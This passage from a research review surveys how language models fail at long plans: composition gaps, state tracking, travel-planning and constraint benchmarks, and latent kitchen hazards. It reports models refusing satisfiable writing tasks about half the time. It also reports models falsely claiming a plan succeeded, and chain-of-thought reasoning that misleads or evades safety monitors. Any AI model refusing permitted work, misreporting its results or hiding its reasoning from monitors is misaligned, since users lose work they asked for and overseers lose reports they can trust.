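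In the railway test, the model must find both the steps and their results. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) supplied both in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking break each of 354 competition-style mathematics problems into smaller ones whose answers a program could check. Six models, ranging from the small Qwen3-8B-Base to DeepSeek-V3.1, tried each smaller problem separately. They also tried the full problem with no help, with a list of the steps, and with the steps and all their answers. Each model had eight attempts at each version and passed if at least one was correct.

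The researchers call it a *composition gap* when a model can solve every smaller problem but fails the full one at every level of help. This happened on 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model.

GPT-5.5, another model, reviewed these failures and attributed 22% to 29% of each model's cases to grading errors, such as a checking program that could not read a correct answer or a reference answer that was wrong. Without those cases, the gap covers 24% to 37% of the problems.

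A check by hand gives reason to lower the estimate further. Wang and colleagues took 18 problems that their own audit had classed as genuine failures to combine steps and gave them, with every intermediate answer, to a different small model, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode turned off. It solved 16 of the 18 at least once. Five of the 18 had faulty reference answers, and one had a wrong intermediate answer. One problem remained a clear example of the gap. Qwen3-8B solved both of its smaller problems in all eight attempts but failed the full problem all eight times when given both answers. The model gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts with the same help.

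The phrase "every step" is also inexact. The researchers held back the last step of each solution because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. They regard this step as combining the earlier results, but it may contain difficult mathematics of its own. Some of the lists also left out a step that the solution needed. A model can therefore fail because it can't do the missing part, even if it combines the other parts correctly.

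The percentages also depend on how Wang and colleagues chose the problems. They kept only problems that Qwen3-8B-Base had failed eight times, even though it could solve the smaller problems that made them up. The result therefore shows that the composition gap exists in models from 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't show that the gap affects a third of mathematics problems.

A simpler comparison from the same study provides better evidence about choosing the steps. Qwen3-8B had failed 38 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. It solved 17 of them when given the correct list of steps without answers, and 5 when given a list from a different problem. The correct list therefore helped because of its content, not just because it made the prompt longer or told the model to work in steps.

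### Following a plan that someone else wrote

Sinha and colleagues set the model a task that required no choices. They gave it a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If "alarm" stands for 88 and "coach" for −31, the totals after these two words are 88 and 57. The model was given both the plan (the sequence of words) and all the knowledge it needed (the dictionary), so a wrong total is a failure of execution.

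In these 2025 tests, the models answered without written reasoning or tools. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 words without a mistake. By the horizon formula, its average accuracy was at most about 95.5% per word.

Sinha and colleagues then tested the parts of the task separately. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers over a long run of turns and at adding pairs of unrelated numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to add each one to a running total, their accuracy slowly declined. It was lowest when they also had to look up the numbers. The models therefore struggled mainly to keep the total correct from turn to turn while doing something else. A planner does something similar when it keeps track of which blocks are clear.

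*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) adds evidence from models of the same family. In its experiments, a model wrote down a counter at every step and read it back at the next. Inserting extra blocks of text into the conversation damaged the counter far more than it damaged the processing of the current item. A model may therefore still fail to carry the state forward correctly even when it writes it down.

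Reasoning changes the picture. In another version of the running-sum test, the model received many words at once and gave only the final sum. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words at which it was right at least 80% of the time:

| Model (2025 or earlier) | Words added in one answer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and other models answering directly | At most 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | More than 100 |
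| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5 must have handled about 99.99% of the words correctly. But a sum is an easy test of execution because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. A model can add them in convenient groups without working out every running total, whereas a planner needs to know the state before every action. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 2 × 2 matrices (small tables of numbers), whose product does depend on their order. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again helped greatly.

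Majority voting over many short answers produced only a small gain, even when the answers together used as many tokens as written reasoning. Voting can correct occasional errors, but it doesn't give a model anywhere to record intermediate results.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Every turn of the running-sum task requires the same small operation, but accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early error did not automatically count against later turns.

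The two remaining explanations were that the conversation gets longer and that it fills up with the model's mistakes. To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, choosing what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The length was the same each time, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors in the history.

Even after an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. The largest models tested without reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect. But all of these models, including the largest, made more errors at turn 100 when the history contained more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, because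 a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct answers may make a model less likely to imitate the text before it. Alternatively, the model may not use its old answers, since the software removes earlier reasoning from the conversation and the models' new reasoning did not refer to previous turns. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Removing old turns helped a model without reasoning. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results, because the checks took up space and contained mistakes.

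A wrong state can also cause later errors without self-conditioning. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes systems that reuse an early mistake, such as a wrong identifier or a missing filter, as if it were correct. Every later step may then follow logically and still be wrong. In the block puzzle, if the model's state has C on the table when it is still on A, the model will reason correctly from that state and try to pick up A, which the rules forbid. In self-conditioning, by contrast, the model becomes worse at performing the next operation.

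Deleting old mistakes from the text may help with the running sum, which exists only in the text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) instead examines systems that act on something outside the conversation. If a hospital system has moved a patient to the wrong bed, deleting the record of the move leaves the patient there and removes the information needed to correct it.

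Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs in more realistic tests, where models searched the web, shopped online or did household tasks in a simulator. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the test. These are loose estimates, because which steps were mistakes is often a matter of opinion in such tasks, and a model may repeat itself for other reasons.

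### Procedures of 5 to 95 steps

In the running-sum task, the researchers announce each step when its turn comes. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) gives models the whole procedure at the start, which is closer to following a written protocol. Each procedure takes two numbers and defines a series of further values, such as *S*₃ = *S*₁ + *S*₂ and then *S*₄ = *S*₃ − *S*₂. The model carries out the steps and returns the last value. The paper tests fifteen open models, from small ones to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, all without tools.

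Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. If errors had simply compounded from the same starting point, accuracy would have fallen much faster, leaving almost no correct answers at 95 steps. The average combines strong models with weak ones and easy operations with hard ones. For instance, accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Accuracy also fell, from 60% to 34%, in procedures where every value stayed below 100, so large numbers don't explain the whole decline.

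Panda and colleagues then checked the written steps of the ten models that usually showed their work and measured how far each model got before its first error. The correct part fell from 89% of the procedure with 5 steps to 28% with 95 steps. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but the share of first errors in which a model skipped a step or used the wrong earlier value rose from 22.5% to 36.3% as the procedures grew longer. Some of the slips were only rounding differences. When the researchers accepted values within 1% of the right one, the correct part for one model, Magistral-Small, rose from 52% to 85%.

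Average accuracy dropped by 24 points when steps could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest one. This is again a problem of keeping track of the state, although here the necessary values are usually still in the text and the model has to find the right one.

Many outputs contained no final answer. Between the shortest and longest procedures, the share with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points, while accuracy fell by 43. Missing answers cannot explain the whole decline, because accuracy among outputs with an answer still dropped from roughly 70% to 30%. Models also wrote too few steps more often as the procedures grew longer. Even when the number of steps looked right, only 37% of outputs had every step correct.

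Seven of the ten models made an error along the way but still reached the right answer in 12% to 20% of cases. Someone who checked only the final number would have missed those errors. Such errors may do no harm in arithmetic, but a single illegal step makes a whole plan invalid.

### Many similar rules and chains of rules

A model that follows explicit rules must find the rule that applies before it can use it. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this with finite-state machines. The rules had the form "from *cat*, on action *red*, go to *desk*", with words chosen so that common sense could not help. The model read all the rules, then received one action at a time and reported the new state.

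Samiei and colleagues compared two machines with 80 rules each, one with 40 states and 2 actions and the other with 2 states and 40 actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed all 50 steps every time on the machine with 40 states, but only about half the time on the one with 2 states. Remembering which of two states it is in should be easy for a model, so the researchers suspect that it had trouble picking the right rule out of 40 that began the same way.

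When models received two actions in one turn and had to answer directly, their performance collapsed. It recovered well when they could reason first and write down the state after the first action. A model that can apply a rule once may therefore fail to apply it twice in a row if it can't write down the intermediate state, as transformer theory would suggest.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, tested newer models with 1,000 invented rules in the prompt, such as "anybody who enters a forest catches fire". Some questions needed a single rule. Others had several independent parts and needed up to eight rules in all. The rest needed chains of two to four steps, in which the conclusion of one rule was the condition for the next.

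| Model and form of the rules | One rule | Several independent parts | A chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, logical notation | 98.0% | 85.9% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.5, English | 80.0% | 91.1% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logical notation | 90.0% | 91.2% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 83.0% | 86.0% | 64.3% |

The drop in the last column is larger than the number of rules alone would explain. At 98% accuracy per rule, a model would get all eight independent applications right 85% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored about that on the independent parts in logical notation, but less than half as high on chains. In a chain, the model must work out the current state before it can identify the next rule it needs, so one wrong conclusion leads it to look for the wrong rule.

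When Yu and colleagues gave three other models, including GPT-5.1, only the rules each question required, the models averaged between 74% and 90% across all question types. They had scored lower with 100 rules in the prompt and lower still with 1,000. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right rule, though the models still made some errors when given only the required rules. A model that can recite a clinical rule but misapplies it might be failing to find the rule when it is needed or failing to apply it correctly.

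### Telling the causes apart

These studies used different models and tasks, so their percentages can't be added up into shares of blame. What can be compared is how well each design isolates a cause:

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the state | Adding numbers to a running total, against adding unrelated pairs | The running total also exposes a model to its own past errors |
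| Self-conditioning | The same turn after histories with few or many errors | The researchers wrote the errors, and nothing outside the text changed |
| Interacting constraints | Railway puzzles with equal search effort but more or less shared track | Puzzles with shared track may differ in other ways |
| Stopping early | Steps written, against steps required | A model that has lost its place may also stop |
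| Finding the right rule | The same number of rules, arranged as 2 states or 40 | The two machines also differ in how many states there are to remember |
| Choosing the steps | The right list of steps, against a list from another problem | The right list may also give away part of the solution |

The altered-history experiment is the best controlled of these, because only the errors vary. The evidence on stopping early is the weakest. Panda and colleagues show that models stop early more often in long procedures, but they didn't make any model continue, so nobody knows how many of the unfinished answers would have been right. Apple's finding that models wrote less as puzzles became harder has the same limitation.

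In the railway puzzles, the simulator carries out the plan, so the model can fail only by submitting a bad layout or writing it in the wrong form. In the running sum, by contrast, the researchers supply the plan, so the model can fail only by carrying it out badly. Reasoning models did well on the running sum as early as 2025, when GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers in one answer, and the reasoning models tested for self-conditioning showed none. But GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of nine reasoning models in November 2026, still failed about 70% of the hard railway puzzles at its first attempt.

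This suggests that reasoning models still have more trouble choosing steps that work together than carrying them out. The conclusion is tentative because adding numbers is much simpler than tracking several cars, and no study has asked the same model both to solve a set of planning problems and to carry out finished plans for those problems. For models that answer without reasoning, execution errors alone are enough to ruin a 15-step plan.

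## Everyday plans with many requirements at once

A week's holiday can have dozens of requirements. The trains have to run on the right days, the museums have to be open, nobody can be in two places at once, and the total cost has to stay within the budget. Each requirement is easy to check, but a change that satisfies one can break another, much as cars on shared track block each other in the railway puzzles.

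Since 2024, researchers have built benchmarks in which models plan trips and shopping lists. The model usually looks up facts with search tools and then writes a complete plan, so most results on these benchmarks do not measure how well models plan without tools.

### Counting requirements and counting plans

The *micro* score is the share of requirements that the plans meet. The *macro* score is the share of plans that meet every requirement in a group, such as everything the traveller asked for. The *success rate*, also called the final pass rate or whole-plan accuracy, is the share of plans that meet every requirement in every group. If one plan meets all ten of its requirements and another meets nine of ten, the micro score is 95% and the success rate is 50%.

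If a model meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time and its failures are independent, about 60% of its plans (0.95¹⁰) will meet all ten.

Requirements in a real plan are seldom independent. A late train can make the traveller miss both a museum visit and a dinner booking. In 100 plans with ten requirements each, a 5% failure rate means 50 failures, and the number of good plans depends on where they fall:

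| How the 50 failures fall | Fully correct plans out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Each in a different plan | 50 |
| Independently | About 60 |
| Ten at a time, in the same five plans | 95 |

The micro score is 95% in all three cases.

### TravelPlanner

TravelPlanner, which Jian Xie and colleagues published in 2024, made this kind of test popular. With six search tools and a database, the model writes an itinerary of several days that must meet the traveller's stated requirements, such as a budget, and common-sense rules, such as using only hotels that exist. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers by Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), gives GPT-4's original success rate as 0.6%, although GPT-4 met single requirements far more often.

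That result is history, but general-purpose models did not quickly master the benchmark. In March 2026, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, put even strong models such as Kimi-K2.5 below 15%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for the task. It first learned from 1,198 successful runs by a larger model and then practised on 1,000 invented trips, with rewards for meeting the requirements. On the 1,000 test trips, its scores rose as follows:

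| Stage of training | Common-sense rules met | Plans meeting all of them | Stated requirements met | Plans meeting all of them | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 55.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| After learning from examples | 77.1% | 33.1% | 40.6% | 31.3% | 19.7% |
| After practice with rewards | 96.9% | 87.4% | 78.7% | 66.5% | 62.8% |

A model this small probably did not become better than Kimi-K2.5 at planning in general. It trained on trips made to resemble the benchmark's, and to see whether the training carried over, Wu and colleagues tested it only on factual questions, not on other planning tasks.

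Other systems divide the work or add checks. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) splits the planning among several copies of a model and reached a success rate of 52.65% with Qwen3-8B. In *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026), a model confirmed each requirement before moving on, and 93.8% of its plans met all the stated requirements. That figure excludes the common-sense rules, so it is not comparable with the success rates.

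### DeepPlanning

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026) presents a harder test, with 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. A travel plan has to account for every minute and every cost. In a sample answer, three people take the 06:19 train from Hefei to Nanjing, allow half an hour to leave the station, and on the second day wait 23 minutes for a museum to open.

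The researchers built each task backwards from a solution. They started with a route and dates, then added personal requests, such as a flight after 7:00 or a three-star hotel with a washing machine. Next they added obstacles that the model could discover only by searching, such as an attraction closed on the planned day. They adjusted the database until exactly one best solution remained. A language model turned the requirements into an ordinary request, and people checked the result.

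A program runs 21 common-sense checks on the plan, grouped into eight categories, and a category counts only if the plan passes every check in it. The personal requests count only if the plan meets them all. A composite score averages the common-sense and personal-request scores, but a plan is fully correct only if both are perfect. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) shows an itinerary with a composite score of 93.8% that fails because it includes the same attraction twice. Missing one of the eight categories is enough to produce that score.

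GPT-5.2 had the best travel result in January, with 35.0% of its plans fully correct. In March, Qwen, the Alibaba team that built the benchmark, added Claude Opus 4.6 to its *DeepPlanning* leaderboard, at 61.5%. The table also includes a smaller model's result, which Xiao and colleagues reported in September. All the models had search tools, and all used reasoning except where stated.

| Model, with the month of the result in 2026 | Common-sense score | Personal-request score | Fully correct travel plans |
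|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, January | 88.5% | 83.3% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, January | 79.3% | 70.9% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 without reasoning, January | 67.5% | 58.8% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 86.1% | 80.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, September | 77.2% | 71.3% | 10.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2 on both parts but produced far more fully correct plans, because its failures were concentrated in fewer plans. If failures had been independent, the two part scores would imply at most 31% correct plans for GPT-5.2, close to its actual result, and at most 24% for Opus 4.6. The same scores imply that GPT-5.2's failed plans missed an average of 1.4 of the eight common-sense categories, compared with 2.9 for Opus 4.6's.

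The gap between getting the parts right and getting the whole right is smaller in shopping tasks. In January, GPT-5.2 chose 84.8% of the right products but got only 54.2% of the carts exactly right. These tasks can require optimal planning because a coupon may make a cart of more expensive products the cheapest overall.

Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5. In the 80 travel runs, they counted 101 cases where decisions did not fit together, such as overlapping activities or days that did not connect, and 86 violations of conditions the traveller had not mentioned, such as booking four people on a flight with two seats left. The model sometimes skipped a search for travel times, or found a price of 100 yuan and wrote 150 in the plan. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), where models plan for several people, missing transport within a city was by far the most common error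 that made a plan invalid.

The composite scores of the three models that Zhang and colleagues compared fell as trips grew from two days to seven. Longer trips need more searches and contain more decisions that can conflict, and these scores do not show which of the two caused the decline.

### Requirements the traveller leaves out

A low success rate does not necessarily come from many small mistakes. In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in July 2026 on 533 possible trips and 267 impossible ones. GPT-5.6 did best, with fully correct plans for 46.2% of the possible trips, compared with 6.6% for the median model.

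Most of GPT-5.6's failures involved facilities that the travellers needed but the request didn't mention. The requests describe the travellers, for instance as elderly or as a family with children, and a fixed table lists the facilities each kind of traveller needs. GPT-5.6 met these unstated needs on only 46.3% of the trips that had them, while it passed every other kind of check at least 86.7% of the time. Invented bookings and impossible timetables mattered much less, since without them its success rate would still have been at most 50.7%.

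Some of the failures may reflect ambiguous requirements, although Qi and colleagues attribute every shortfall to the model or the software around it. They checked that each possible trip has a plan with a perfect score, but the request may not contain enough information to find that plan. Two sensible travel agents might disagree about what an elderly couple needs, and plans are scored only against the needs listed in the table.

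GPT-5.6 did much better on the impossible trips, correctly naming the obstacle in 97.0% of them. The obstacles were a nonexistent hotel or other named item, a direct flight that no airline operated, or a budget below the lowest possible cost. A single search can reveal either of the first two, so they are easier to recognise than an unreachable goal in a block puzzle.

In a real conversation, a model also has to decide whether to plan, ask for clarification or report that a trip is impossible. *Trip+* (2026) finds that models still misjudge which to do. Even valid plans may not suit the traveller. Gemini 3.1 Pro's valid plans scored 0.90 on hard constraints but 0.64 on softer preferences.

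### Adding constraints one at a time

Travel tasks differ in too many ways to show how much each extra requirement lowers performance. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) measured this with short writing tasks. In one, the model must write an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e" or any word longer than eight letters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

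The study has 36 kinds of constraint and combines one to twelve of them in a prompt. A program checks each one and rejects combinations it can detect are contradictory. The 15 models include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three Llama models. In the main test, each model answered in one attempt without being prompted to plan first.

With *k* constraints, the average chance of meeting any one of them was close to

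72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹.

Each added constraint lowered the pass rate across constraints by about 8% of its previous value. The chance of meeting all constraints at once fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and below 2% with eleven. GPT-5.5 first dropped below 50% at seven constraints and Claude Opus 4.7 at six, while 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. The fitted curve declines smoothly, with each added constraint removing about 31% of the remaining successes, although Vasileva calls the decline a phase transition.

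Success rates fell more for some constraints than for others. Models almost always wrote the right number of sentences when that was the only constraint, but only 54% of the time across all the prompts. The success rate for avoiding a given word fell less, from 98% to 90%. Vasileva suggests that success rates fall fastest for constraints that a model must track throughout its answer.

She also concludes that failures are nearly independent, because the average correlation between pairs of constraints is only 0.067. Weak correlations can still matter when there are many pairs. With six constraints, GPT-5.5 met each one 85.8% of the time on average. If failures were independent, it would have met all six in about 40% of its answers, but it did so in at least half. Part of the difference may be because some prompts have easier constraints than others.

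Refusals also make failures cluster, since an answer that declines the task can fail many constraints at once. When they failed prompts that could be satisfied, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half the time, GPT-5.5 refused 17% of the time, and the Llama models and Grok 4.1 refused less than 1% of the time. When the prompt banned a letter, GPT-5.2 refused in 443 of its 493 failures and Grok 4.1 in none of its 427. The score counts refusals and violations alike. A wrong refusal is a nuisance, but users can spot it more easily than a violation in an answer that looks finished.

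The limit of five or six constraints that Vasileva reports does not apply to other tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 fell below 50% at three constraints in that study, yet 61.5% of its DeepPlanning trips passed eight categories of checks and met every personal request. Counting words and letters is unusually hard for language models, and the travel task let the model look up information. Results also depend on how long the answer can be. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its limit increased from 4,096 tokens to 16,384, so some of the failures at the lower limit came from running out of tokens.

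### Why a plan failed

A block puzzle gives the model the complete state and all the rules. Travel and shopping tasks also test whether it can find missing facts, notice unstated conditions, and balance time, distance and money. These tasks are more realistic, but a failed plan has more possible causes.

A model may fail a task because it never found the information it needed. One version of TravelPlanner, which *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) calls "sole planning", rules this out by supplying all the facts at the start. In the other benchmarks, the score depends partly on how much searching the rules allow. DeepPlanning allows 400 tool calls, and GPT-5.2 made about 224 per travel task. *TREK* allows 15, so some of the failures on it may come from the limit.

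The grading can also be wrong. TravelPlanner and DeepPlanning use a second language model to convert the written itinerary into data before a program checks it, and a mistake in that conversion can make a good plan fail. A program can also accept an answer that is useless in practice. In Vasileva's study, 82.4% of the answers that passed a rule requiring blocks of computer code contained empty blocks.

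A benchmark's reference answers may also be wrong. In March 2026, Qwen revised several of DeepPlanning's shopping tasks and corrected some of the reference answers. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2's share of fully correct carts rose from 42.5% to 54.0%, while GPT-5's fell from 44.2% to 42.1%, putting DeepSeek-V3.2 ahead.

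## How the errors read and who notices them

Most people who ask a model for a plan have no program to check it, so they read it and judge whether it makes sense. This is a poor way to find a broken rule. In the faulty block plan, "pick up B and stack it on C" names real blocks and serves the goal, but A is on B by then. The plan lists only actions, so a reader has to work out where the blocks are after each one to see the problem.

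A model continuing its own draft has the same difficulty. In *TOPOBENCH*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V3.2 the first 15% of a correct puzzle solution, planted an error in it and asked the model to finish. In one version they changed the drawn board but not the list of moves, so the two disagreed. In another they added an illegal move and a matching board, so the text was consistent and the error could be found only by checking the rules. On Bridges, a puzzle about linking numbered islands, the mismatch lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points and the illegal move by 10.6. The researchers conclude that the model is largely unable to check its work against the rules.

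That conclusion is too strong. On a second puzzle, the two errors reduced performance by about the same amount (11.7 and 11.3 points). The model normally solves about 74% of the Bridges puzzles, so it must have recovered from the illegal move in most of those it could solve.

### Six kinds of error

Researchers use many names for planning errors, but most of the errors fall into six kinds. The block puzzle, in which C starts on A and the goal is A on B on C, can illustrate them all:

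| Error | Example | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden step | The plan starts with "pick up A", although C is on it | Compare the step with its preconditions |
| Forgotten earlier change | The plan stacks A on B, then picks up B | Write down the state after every step |
| Dropped rule | The request says C must never touch the table, but the plan puts it there | Test the whole plan against each line of the request |
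| Early stop | The plan ends with B on C and A still on the table | Compare the last state with the goal |
| Unneeded steps | The plan takes ten actions where six are enough | Look for repeated states and compare with a shortest plan |
| False claim of success | A is still on the table, but the answer says the tower is complete | Work out the last state and ignore the claim |

These errors often occur together. The unfinished seven-disk Tower of Hanoi answer, for example, combined an illegal move, an early stop and a false claim of success. Forgetting an earlier change usually leads to a forbidden step, and a validator reports the same precondition violation whether the model misread the rule or tracked the state incorrectly.

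Rule violations can cluster in a few situations. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the board game Ludo, Qwen-Plus made illegal moves 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time when a roll would have taken a piece past the finishing square, which it must land on exactly. Someone who knew only the average would not know which moves to check.

On dropped rules, Albayaydh and colleagues cite the error analysis of TravelPlanner, in which models lost track of constraints as their number grew. The models also lost track of the overall trip while working on one part of it.

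Unneeded steps can cause failures even in plans that pass validation. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) compares plans written by language models with plans from a search program. After one try at repair, 23% of attempts with gpt-oss-20b still ended in an invalid plan, against 4% with GPT-5 mini. But the search program did 9.8 points better even on tasks where the models' plans had always been valid. Much of the difference on tasks with dependent actions came from extra or misordered steps. In *LLM-WikiRace* by Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), where models travel between Wikipedia articles by following links, even strong models often went in loops after a wrong turn.

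How often an error appears is a poor guide to how much damage it does. Maniparambil and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label 455 failed attempts by DeepSeek V3.2. It labeled 33% as containing repeated reasoning and only 4% as containing rule violations. Yet deliberately inserting repeated reasoning did no harm, while inserting a rule violation lowered performance by about 11 points. The 4% figure may be too low, because a model judge can also overlook violations.

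Stronger models' failures look more convincing. In the nine-puzzle study by Utsho and colleagues, nearly half of all answers from Kimi K2 Thinking were incomplete or unreadable, which anyone would notice. GPT-5 Pro produced almost no such answers, so nearly all its failures were wrong answers that were complete and well-formed.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A grader who looks only at the final answer can't tell sound reasoning from luck. *Constrained Wikigame* addresses this by adding rules about article categories to the game of moving through Wikipedia by following links. Without these rules, a model might win by remembering well-connected articles. The model has to justify each link it chooses, and the benchmark scores the validity of that reasoning separately from success, rule violations and route efficiency.

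In some puzzles, a program can check every intermediate position. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) selected 300 of these puzzles in 20 varieties. Such checks find the step that breaks a rule, but a position can obey every rule and still have no solution. In the experiment with planted errors, the most damaging error on Bridges was a wrong opening that had not yet broken any rule. It lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, about twice as much as the illegal move did.

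A stricter method compares each step with a reference plan. *DisasterBench* (2026), in which models connect software tools into a workflow, requires a plan to have the same tools, inputs and links between steps as the reference. One wrong link can send the wrong data to every later tool, so the main score gives no credit for a nearly correct plan. Separate scores for tools, inputs and links help locate the mistake. Unlike a validator, this method can reject a workable plan because it differs from the reference.

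### Plans that run but do harm

A plan can also pass every precondition check and still be dangerous. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models write complete plans for 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. The simulator checks whether each step is possible and tracks less obvious changes, such as bacteria spreading from raw meat to a cutting board. After the last step, it checks for hazards such as contaminated food or a stove left on. Lu and colleagues call these *latent failures* because nothing goes visibly wrong when they occur.

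In one plan, GPT-5.4 handled raw bacon and then touched the bread with unwashed hands. It also never turned off the stove. Turning it off later would have fixed the second error, but no later step could have made the bread safe.

The published totals show how many faulty plans a check of preconditions alone would have passed:

| Model | Plans with no impossible step, out of 100 | Of those, plans with a latent failure | Plans with no failure |
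|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 4 | 11 |

Of the 75 plans that would have passed, 34 were faulty. A program can detect these faults, as the simulator did, but only if someone has written the rules for them. Some failures involve steps that recipes rarely mention, such as washing dirty eggshells, so they resemble cases where models missed unstated needs when planning trips.

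When GPT-5.4 received feedback after each action and could replan, impossible steps fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The simulator's updates did not reveal latent failures, and the extra actions gave the model more opportunities to contaminate something.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Someone who doubts a plan may turn to the reasoning that the model wrote before it. That reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

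| How the reasoning misleads | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification for it | Add a hint that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Writing helps the model calculate, but the words do not describe the calculation | Change or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether performance suffers |
| The exact wording carries information that a reader cannot see | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether performance drops |

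Reasoning steps written in ordinary language are hard to classify exactly as valid or invalid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Beyond Semantics* by training small transformers to solve mazes. Each training example contained a standard program's search record, followed by the path the program found. The researchers could then replay the search record and path that a trained model wrote to check them. When the model's path was correct, its search record was valid 93.2% of the time on the easiest mazes and 51.8% of the time on the hardest.

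Models trained on search records taken from unrelated mazes found a correct path 83.3% of the time on new mazes of the training type, although none of the records they produced was valid. Models trained on the right records found a correct path 79.9% of the time. Rewarding correct paths did not reliably improve the records. In one model, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of those paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

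These networks had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial models. The check was also strict, since one wrong entry made a whole record invalid. But the experiment shows that intermediate text can be useful without describing a valid method. *State over Tokens* (2025) suggests this is because a model uses the words as memory between calculations, and they can serve that purpose whatever they mean in English.

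*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 commercial and open models by removing single steps from their reasoning. For most general-purpose models, this seldom changed the answer. The reasoning model o4-mini was an exception, needing 74% to 88% of its steps on five of six tasks. A model may not need written reasoning for the easier tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, but is more likely to need it for a long plan.

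The trend among the newest models is mixed. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and less faithful in some scenarios. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less of it in the more powerful ones. These tests mostly concern safety monitoring rather than planning. Someone checking a plan can treat a wrong state in the reasoning as a useful warning, but can't assume the plan is valid because the reasoning looks sound.

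### Models as checkers

In 2024 Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and block-stacking problems. GPT-4 often did worse when it criticised and revised its own answers, even though checking a plan should be easier than finding one. It did much better when an exact program judged its answers. GPT-4 is now an old model, and self-checking has improved since.

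In the kitchen study, each model received its own draft with a checklist of common faults and wrote a corrected plan. The average number of failures per plan changed as follows:

| Model | First draft | After self-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.86 | 1.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.70 | 2.16 |
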